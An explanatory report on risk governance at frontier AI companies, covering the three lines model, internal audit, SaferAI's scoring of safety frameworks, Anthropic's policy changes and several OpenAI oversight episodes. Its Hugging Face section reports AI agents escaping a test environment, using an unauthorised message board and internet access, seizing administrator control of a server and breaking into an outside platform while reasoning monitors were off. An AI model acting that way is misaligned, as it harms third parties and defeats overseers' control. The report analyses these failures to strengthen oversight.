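# Risk governance failures at frontier AI companies: missing oversight, audit and independence

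## How risk governance is meant to work

Risk governance is the set of roles, rules and checks that determine who in an organisation makes risk decisions and who verifies them. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used it for decades. Researchers have more recently begun to ask how it would work at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The concern at these companies is catastrophic harm from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from one that its developers can no longer control.

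A safety framework is a company's policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. At least twelve of these companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though many of the frameworks' measures are voluntary. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores the frameworks, finds that most companies do not document an independent risk officer, an internal audit function or board oversight of risk decisions.

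Suppose a company has finished training a model. In one test, the model helped novices break into computer networks far more than its predecessor did, and the testers disagree about how much weight to give the result. The safeguards team wants three more weeks, but a competitor is about to launch. Someone must now make a go/no-go decision, which means choosing whether to proceed with, delay or stop the training or release of a model. Risk governance determines who makes that decision, who may object before the release, and who checks afterwards that the process worked.

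### The decision in three lines

Other industries usually organise risk governance around the three lines model, which divides the work among those who take risks, those who advise and challenge, and those who audit. The model probably dates from around 2000 and became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, maintains the standard version, which was called the "three lines of defense" until the IIA (2020) dropped the last two words. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), "defense" suggested that the whole point was to control and avoid risk.

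The first line builds the product and manages its risks. In Schuett's version for an AI company, it runs from the research lead whose team trained the model, through middle managers, to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. That executive is the risk owner, the senior manager who makes decisions about a given risk and answers for them. In the example, the owner reads the test result, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and decides whether to launch. The first line also reports the level of risk to the board. Schuett advises against splitting the owner's role between two executives, because that dilutes responsibility.

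The second line supports the first line and challenges its decisions. It is headed by the risk officer, often called a chief risk officer, an executive who runs the risk process and challenges risk owners but owns no risk decisions. The officer's staff might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or whether the result crosses a threshold in the safety framework. These staff are part of the company's challenge function, the people with the expertise and standing to dispute management's risk decisions before those decisions take effect. Lawyers who only advise can also belong to the second line, but those with the power to decide belong to the first.

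The officer can object to a launch but does not decide whether it goes ahead. The objection carries weight because the officer reports both to the chief executive and to the board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee management's risk decisions. An owner who overrules the officer can expect the directors to hear about it.

The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of management. They test whether risk controls work and report to the board, usually to its audit committee, a role Schuett describes as to "supervise the supervisors". They have no vote on the release, but afterwards they might check whether the testers followed their protocol, whether the officer's objection reached the directors, and whether the officer's own methods hold up. The board oversees all of this and can replace the chief executive. An external audit, a review of risks, controls or compliance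 by a party outside the company, adds a check that does not depend on the company's employees.

The three lines of defense model has known weaknesses, most of which Schuett draws from the literature on banks. First-line managers have often been rewarded for profit rather than caution. Second-line staff can be too close to the people they challenge, lack the skill to challenge them, or see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of control may also create a false sense of security, since people in each layer can rely on the others. The lack of skill seems especially problematic at an AI company, where the people best able to interpret a strange test result are often the ones who built the AI model. Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk.

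### Risk owner and risk officer

In SaferAI's scheme, the risk owner is the manager who makes decisions about a risk, while the risk officer must be independent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) look for both roles in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies. They expect the officer to be accountable for the process running properly but "not be the risk owner". A company that names an executive as owner of cyber risk has therefore made clear who decides, but has not yet added any independence.

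A single job can combine first-line and second-line duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, which is first-line work, and also oversees how the company implements its framework, which is second-line work. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the post belonged to.

SaferAI bases its scoring on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues for keeping the jobs apart because, without a separate risk officer, deadlines and performance targets are likely to shape senior managers' decisions at the expense of safety.

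In the example, a three-week delay would certainly lose the owner's division revenue and market position, while the harm from releasing too early is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. The evidence also leaves room for judgement, since the novices in the test may have been unusually able, or the existing filters might stop most real attackers. An owner who also assesses the risk can settle each of these doubts in favour of launching without lying to anyone. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that researchers who test models they have built face the same problem, because they have strong incentives to ship and may play down a bad result "consciously or not".

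Having a separate officer puts those judgements before somebody who should have less at stake in the launch date, although the pressure remains. This only works if the officer's pay and prospects do not depend on the launch as well. Campos and colleagues also propose that companies do most of the risk work before the final training run, when no release date is near. In the example, the company would have decided months earlier what test score meant a delay.

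### Six parts of governance

Campos and colleagues divide risk governance into six parts, each of which guards against a different failure. Decision-making covers the risk owners, a management committee for risk, go/no-go protocols and a procedure for escalating sudden changes. If nobody has assigned these responsibilities, a risk can go unmanaged because two teams each assume the other is handling it. Advice and challenge covers the risk officer and a central risk team, and guards against the deadline pressure described above.

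Culture matters because the people who first notice a problem usually work several levels below the people who decide. If every manager in between gains from passing on good news, only a small fraction of the bad news reaches the top executive, who then underestimates the risk without meaning to. Campos and colleagues therefore want anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation and leaders who talk about safety sincerely.

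Board oversight counterbalances executives who optimise for short-term performance, because directors are expected to look further ahead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to have an audit committee, and financial firms often add a risk committee. Without regular independent audits, risk processes "can quickly deteriorate in quality and become purely performative". The sixth part is transparency. Regulators and the public cannot judge whether a company manages risk adequately unless it discloses its risks, governance structure and incidents.

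These parts depend on one another. A board committee without auditors, for example, hears about risk only from the executives it oversees.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" in its corporate governance sense of a specific team with its own reporting line to the board, not in the looser sense of any audit that a company carries out on itself. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from management. Schuett treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives hold the information and may tell the board what it wants to hear. A risk officer only partly solves this problem because the officer is also part of management. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's report on the size of a risk.

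Schuett thinks AI developers need internal audit more than most companies, because their risk assessment methods are new and many of the risks have no track record. Some of the methods will be wrong, and when he wrote, no developer seemed to have a team responsible for finding out which. A safety test can mislead if the company never tested for the ability that matters, if laboratory results don't carry over to the real world, or if the model behaves differently because it can tell it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results.

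Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause is extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Interviews and documents might reveal whether they reached that conclusion honestly. Schuett suggests that auditors could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire them could speak to someone who does not report to management, without taking sensitive information outside the company.

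Schuett also sets out three limits. The first is that auditing can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its GPT-4 model, and he thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of the methods, which might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that haste is expensive too, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This answers the objection only in part, because investors were reacting to a public embarrassment, and a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe may not move a share price at all.

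Capture by senior management is a more damaging problem for internal audit. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and a captured audit team could be worse for directors than no team because it could give them false confidence. Schuett recommends using external auditors to complement the internal team rather than replace it, since outsiders may lack context, have less access to sensitive information and see the company at only one point in time.

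The last limit is the auditors' ability. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. No audit methodology for frontier AI existed when he wrote. For now, auditors could probably check whether a company followed its test protocol more reliably than they could judge whether the protocol was any good.

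### What an audit function would cover, and its costs

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open. These questions have some regulatory relevance because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but does not specify who does the assessing. The table lists the paper's options for what to audit and whom to employ.

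| Choice | Option | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model: dangerous abilities, reliability of tests and filters | Direct evidence about the source of the risk | Needs scarce specialists, can delay releases, and findings date quickly |
| Scope | Surrounding systems: security, monitoring, incident response | Tests controls in live use, with ordinary IT audit skills | Does not show how dangerous the model is |
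| Scope | Governance: decision rights, escalation, board oversight | Cheapest, and findings last longest | Can find sound procedures while technical controls fail |
| Staffing | In-house team | Knows the company and keeps secrets inside it | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Staffing | Internal team plus outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with expertise and credibility | Harder to coordinate; responsibility for findings can blur |
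| Staffing | Fully outsourced | Quick to set up and looks independent | Sensitive data leaves the company; the provider may also sell it consultancy |

In the running example, an audit of the model would check whether the hacking test measured the model's real ability. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether monitoring would catch an attacker who used the model, and a governance audit would check whether the risk officer had a proper chance to object. Gomez and colleagues use the credit agency Equifax to show why a governance audit alone is not enough. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017.

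Some favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists. A company can also change the arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

Auditors usually examine high-risk areas about once a year, but major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. A yearly finding may therefore describe a model that the company has already replaced. Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable systems. For faster-moving risks, they suggest focused reviews of six to eight weeks or continuous automated checks. More frequent manual audits take safety staff and engineers away from their own work, while automation requires upfront money and specialist skills.

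Deciding how much auditors can see may be the hardest choice. Under professional standards, auditors should have access to everything they need, but at an AI company that can include the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little risk, and Gomez and colleagues see a clear case for sharing them with auditors. Written procedures describe how controls should work, though they would also help an attacker get around those controls. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, but auditors need them to tell whether staff follow the procedures. Weights, system logs and detailed test results are the most dangerous to share, but an auditor who sees none of these can say little about the model itself.

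Companies can give outside reviewers limited access to sensitive evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period, with a limit on its rate of queries. Companies can also set up secure rooms from which no data can leave. METR, another evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly through the company's responses to a detailed checklist, without inspecting the most sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but the reviewer depends heavily on the company's own account. If auditors cannot get the technical evidence even under such controls, Gomez and colleagues recommend that they offer only "limited assurance", a weaker form of conclusion, and explain how the missing evidence affects it.

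## What the published safety frameworks promise

Most safety frameworks mention oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, meaning an intention to set up internal and external oversight, as an element the frameworks share. That intention can range from a board committee with the power to reverse a launch to a passing reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". SaferAI has tried to measure this difference with its scores.

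Stelling and colleagues first published their study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It covers the twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework and then did so. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Many of the criteria match practices that had broad support in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues. The survey appeared a few months before Anthropic released the first version of its policy. This overlap is some reason to think that SaferAI's criteria are not arbitrary, but it is weak evidence that the practices reduce risk.

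### How the governance score works

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, and 90% or 100% for comprehensive treatment. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

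The governance score is a weighted average of the six parts of governance. Anthropic's result, from the study's appendix, works out as follows.

| Part | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 7.0 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Board and other oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
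| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 49.4, rounded to 49% |

Each part is an average, which can hide large differences. Anthropic's 50% for oversight averages 25% for its board and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. OpenAI scores 90% for its board committee but has no outside body, so its average is 45%. Anthropic therefore scores slightly higher on oversight even though it has no board risk committee.

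Some of the central functions also count for surprisingly little in the scores. The risk officer is one of six criteria under advice and challenge, so it determines about 3% of the governance score and less than 1% of a company's overall score. Internal audit and the board committee each determine 10% of the governance score. A company with perfect marks for all three functions and nothing else would score 23% on governance, just above the median. The individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the total to whether a company has these functions.

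### Risk officers, auditors and directors

The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. Anthropic scores highest, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. That looks generous, because the officer also approves releases. Cohere, a smaller developer, gets 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, whom Schuett would treat as a risk owner. On a strict reading, none of the twelve companies clearly documents an independent risk officer.

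OpenAI has no such executive, but it scores 90% for a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The group does much of the second-line work. But OpenAI scores only 50% for its challenge function, because its leaders can also make decisions without the group. No company describes an established central team that coordinates all its risk work. The chipmaker NVIDIA comes closest, with 50%.

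Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit. Microsoft has the highest score in the study's main text, 50%, because it places its framework under wider corporate procedures that include "independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed the procedures.

External audit is more common. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scores 75% for a roughly annual outside review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the example of the model that helps novices break into networks, Anthropic's reviewer could confirm that the right people had received the test report and signed off on the release, but would not check whether they had interpreted the result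 correctly. OpenAI commits to outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, score well for having a board risk committee, at 90% each. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders and reverse their decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scores 25% because its directors approve the policy and receive risk reports but have no designated committee. The other nine companies score 10% or less.

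Risk committees of senior managers are rarer still. G42 scores 90% for a governance board that brings together its top lawyer and the managers in charge of responsible AI and technology risk. Meta gets 25% for mentioning a leadership team, and every other company gets 0% in the main text.

The companies do much better on go/no-go decisions, where most score at least 50% and six score 75%. They are fairly open about how they decide on a release, but much less open about who can contest the decision or check it afterwards. Executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

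### A median of 20% and a ceiling of 75%

Anthropic has the highest governance total at 49%, followed by G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. The median is 20%. xAI (16%), Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (11%) fall below it, though they build some of the most capable models. These figures come from the main text and differ by a few points from those in the appendix for some companies, such as OpenAI, which has 39% there.

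Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion. It would have Microsoft's risk owners, G42's management committee, OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's reporting channels, among other practices. This company would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, where the median is 17%.

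One explanation is that nobody has yet worked out how to set a measurable limit on the risk from a frontier model, so companies have little to copy. Better governance doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, because AI companies could adopt the risk committees and auditors that already exist in other industries. If this is right, most companies have weak governance commitments because they have not chosen to make stronger ones.

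There are two reasons to be careful with the ceiling. First, some of the promises behind it come from companies that may risk little by making them. A firm with less capable models is less likely to face a release decision in which following its own rules would lose it a great deal of money, a possibility Stelling and colleagues raise themselves. Second, SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42 has the best score for a management risk committee and for external audit, so SaferAI helped draft some of the "best practice among peers" that it scored.

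Excluding G42 lowers the best score for a management committee from 90% to 25% and the best score for external audit from 90% to 75%. Under the study's weights, the combined best-practice score then falls from 75% to about 70%, while the median of the remaining eleven companies is 17%. The conflict of interest matters for G42's own ranking, but the gap between typical and best practice remains without G42.

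### Changes during 2025

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, drew on model cards and research papers as well as frameworks, so comparing them with the later scores would mix changes in the companies with changes in the method. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published governance scores for five companies. These are a better baseline because they use the same criteria and weights as the later scores.

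In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. At the time, its framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, replaced these names with "appropriate governance function", and DeepMind's score fell to 10%. The councils may well have kept meeting, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who should have reviewed a given model, or ask those people whether they did.

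This 80-point fall was easy to miss in DeepMind's total governance score. It lowered the total by less than three points because the advisory committee is another of the six criteria under advice and challenge.

xAI also weakened its text. In February 2025 it committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Its score for external audit fell from 50% to 10%, and its score for escalation procedures from 75% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. Some could reflect lessons about which commitments were workable, but without a published explanation, nobody outside can tell a lesson from a retreat.

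Between July 2025 and the later study, OpenAI's score for its challenge function fell from 75% to 50%, while Anthropic's score for naming risk owners rose from 25% to 50%. Neither company revised its framework during the assessment. The researchers seem to have changed their minds, perhaps when they compared the companies again for consistency. A 25-point shift on one criterion is therefore within the range of ordinary disagreement about what a sentence means. The fall in DeepMind's score is much larger and has an obvious cause in the text.

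### Documents and conduct

The most serious limitation of these scores is that they measure only what companies write. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports such results. xAI still scores 75% for reporting its risks externally, one of the highest scores on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues cite the Grok 4 release as an example of a company failing to follow through, but their method does not let them deduct points for it.

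The scores can also understate a company's oversight. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA all score 0% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, although they must have audit committees because they are listed in the United States. The zero means that their frameworks give such a committee no role in AI risk, but their directors may still discuss the subject. Likewise, a company could have excellent internal auditors who already look at AI and get no credit for them if its framework doesn't mention them.

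SaferAI responds that companies should document these arrangements publicly, so a framework that scores low is at least inadequate as written. This is a good response if frameworks are meant to let regulators and the public hold companies to their commitments, but it is less convincing if they are mainly working documents for staff, who may already know which council reviews a model. Stelling and colleagues leave open which purpose frameworks should serve, but they think current ones suit internal experimentation better than outside accountability.

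The scores also don't measure how well companies carry out their commitments. A company could score highly for committing to an external audit and then hire auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems. Scoring involves judgement too. For example, different parts of the same study score G42's commitment to independent internal audits of compliance with its policy at 10%, 25% and 50%, presumably because the researchers updated only some passages. Microsoft's internal audit score is 50% in the main text and 75% in the appendix, which is enough to account for the appendix's higher governance ceiling of 78%.

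None of this changes the main findings much. Seven companies get 0% for internal audit because their frameworks contain nothing relevant, and few readers would find an audit function in them. The ranking of companies a few points apart is much less reliable. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can check the text and substitute a different number.

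### Anthropic's policy since version 3

The 49% for Anthropic refers to its May 2025 policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3, which dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic's models pose, the safeguards in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

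The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They then send that decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy that SaferAI scored, the trust received this kind of material before deployment, but the new policy requires only that the executives share it promptly after they approve the report. The reports are not timed to each new model, so this procedure alone does not bring every release to the directors' attention.

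The one important exception is when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report. This involves the directors when a competitive company is most likely to rationalise going ahead. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role", so the judgement probably falls to the same two executives.

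Outside review has become stronger on paper, but it is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

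The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review. This freedom to publish goes beyond what any of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised, since all of them scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside findings.

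The gaps in the core functions remain. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but does not assign them to an audit team independent of management. The annual outside review still covers only procedure. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has both first-line and second-line duties and can also receive staff reports of violations. Anthropic partly offsets this by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command and by requiring that complaints about the officer reach at least one director.

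### A second panel's view in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment of the other companies. For the summer edition, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

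These grades and SaferAI's measure somewhat different things. The institute's governance category covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, while risk governance in the narrower sense is one of four indicators in a separate category for safety frameworks. The panel also considered company surveys and other evidence beyond the frameworks. These differences may be why DeepMind ranks above Meta here but below it in SaferAI's governance scores. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot recalculate a grade as they can the 49%.

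The two assessments largely agree on the functions themselves. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, named independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies were failing to meet. By summer 2026, five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had published fuller frameworks, but the institute found that these still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups, because the institute had published scores on SaferAI's criteria the year before.

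The recommendations to individual companies are more informative than the grades. The Future of Life Institute urges DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit, and finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It asks Meta to create a way to audit its framework. It finds no procedure at xAI connecting a breached risk threshold to the decision to deploy, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove its leaders' power to override its advisory committee, which is the most developed in SaferAI's study.

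## What happened inside the companies

A framework can give a committee strong powers that nobody ever uses. Four episodes, all involving OpenAI, show how particular checks worked under pressure. Most of the evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and post-mortems, which over-represent failures because a review that quietly postpones a launch rarely leads to a lawsuit.

### The removal of Sam Altman

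In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered to a nonprofit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. The board dismissed him on 17 November, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

The directors had got much of their information through irregular channels. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, passed screenshots and records of text messages to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, who then set out his concerns for the other directors in a 52-page memo. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified in 2026 that these concerns had strengthened the board's own worries about deceit and Altman's resistance to oversight. She was speaking at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Sutskever said he had been thinking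 about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Altman returned after five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dispute to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

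That finding limits what the case can show about risk decisions, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, so it should also be read with some caution. Even so, the directors depended on two senior executives who were willing to go around their chief executive. Internal auditors of the kind Schuett describes would have given them a regular source of information. Auditors would not have solved the board's other problem, that it had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep the company together without him.

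### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before their first release. Microsoft has described it as a "comprehensive pre-release review process" and cites GPT-4 as one of the models that went through it.

In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. It did so against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. When the *New York Times* asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version, and that the joint board had approved the test only afterwards.

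Microsoft's description of the board is accurate but incomplete, because some people in India had already used GPT-4 by the time the board reviewed it. Microsoft ran Bing and could turn the model on there on its own, so the review only worked if Microsoft chose to wait for it. Semafor reported in 2023 that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what it had learned from users there.

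### Less than a week for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had a preparedness team that tested models for catastrophic risks. The team sent its results as a scorecard to the new Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leaders made the final decision. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* says that the team had less than a week for its tests and that OpenAI sent out the party invitations before testing started. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners.

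An OpenAI representative gave a fuller defence in an article carried by the Sun Journal. The team had done dry runs in the weeks before it received the model and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the representative had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

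The fallback plan answers part of the criticism well, because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without having to release a worrying model. But it could work only if a few days were enough to find a problem and somebody was willing to call the result alarming with the party already planned. The case is evidence that the testers were under pressure, though only weak evidence that their review failed, because nobody has shown that the tests missed a dangerous ability.

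### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of its AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

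The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' activity then crashed an internal server on 4 July. Responders rebuilt the server after finding that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was, although other staff had seen it twice. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

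OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It had automated monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting such work, which suggests that those rights had been unclear. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing would become the default, whereas on 27 June staff looked for a reason to stop the run.

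In its report, OpenAI names the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-launch review would not have caught it. Much of the risk governance in published frameworks focuses on release decisions, and this incident happened well before that stage.

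California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them "in a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, a kind of failure that internal auditors look for. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

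OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The allegation of missed warnings is fairly well supported, because OpenAI's own report describes the June alert. Other allegations are harder to judge. For example, the complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report says it made the connection itself on 20 July and then told Hugging Face.

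### Who can overrule the executives

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman among its leaders. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured to raise capital more easily, and California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed it to do so (Fortune, 2025).

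The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. The same is true of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This separates them somewhat from directors who must also consider investors.

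Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Fortune* reported that month, in an article on the filing, that the seven co-founders hold a single share through a company, and that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

| Body | What it can block | Who appoints it | Who can change its powers |
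|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Any model release it considers unsafe | The foundation's board | Presumably the foundation's board, within the agreements with the two states |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Risk Report that rests largely on marginal risk; it can also replace most directors | The existing trustees, under terms Anthropic published in 2023 | A large supermajority of stockholders, under the 2023 terms |
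| Anthropic's founders | Almost any shareholder decision outside the trust's board seats | Nobody: the seven co-founders hold the share together | Their control ends if fewer than three remain in the holding company for 90 days |

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's trust, which usually has to work through the directors it elects. Those directors can dismiss a chief executive but may be reluctant to do so over one disputed model.

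The founders' vote protects Anthropic from impatient investors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote, which should weaken their financial motive for a rushed launch. But some of them also run the company, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust therefore matters most when the executives misjudge a risk, because the founders' vote adds no independent check in that case. If changes to the trust still need a supermajority of stockholders, any change would need votes from both the founders and other stockholders.

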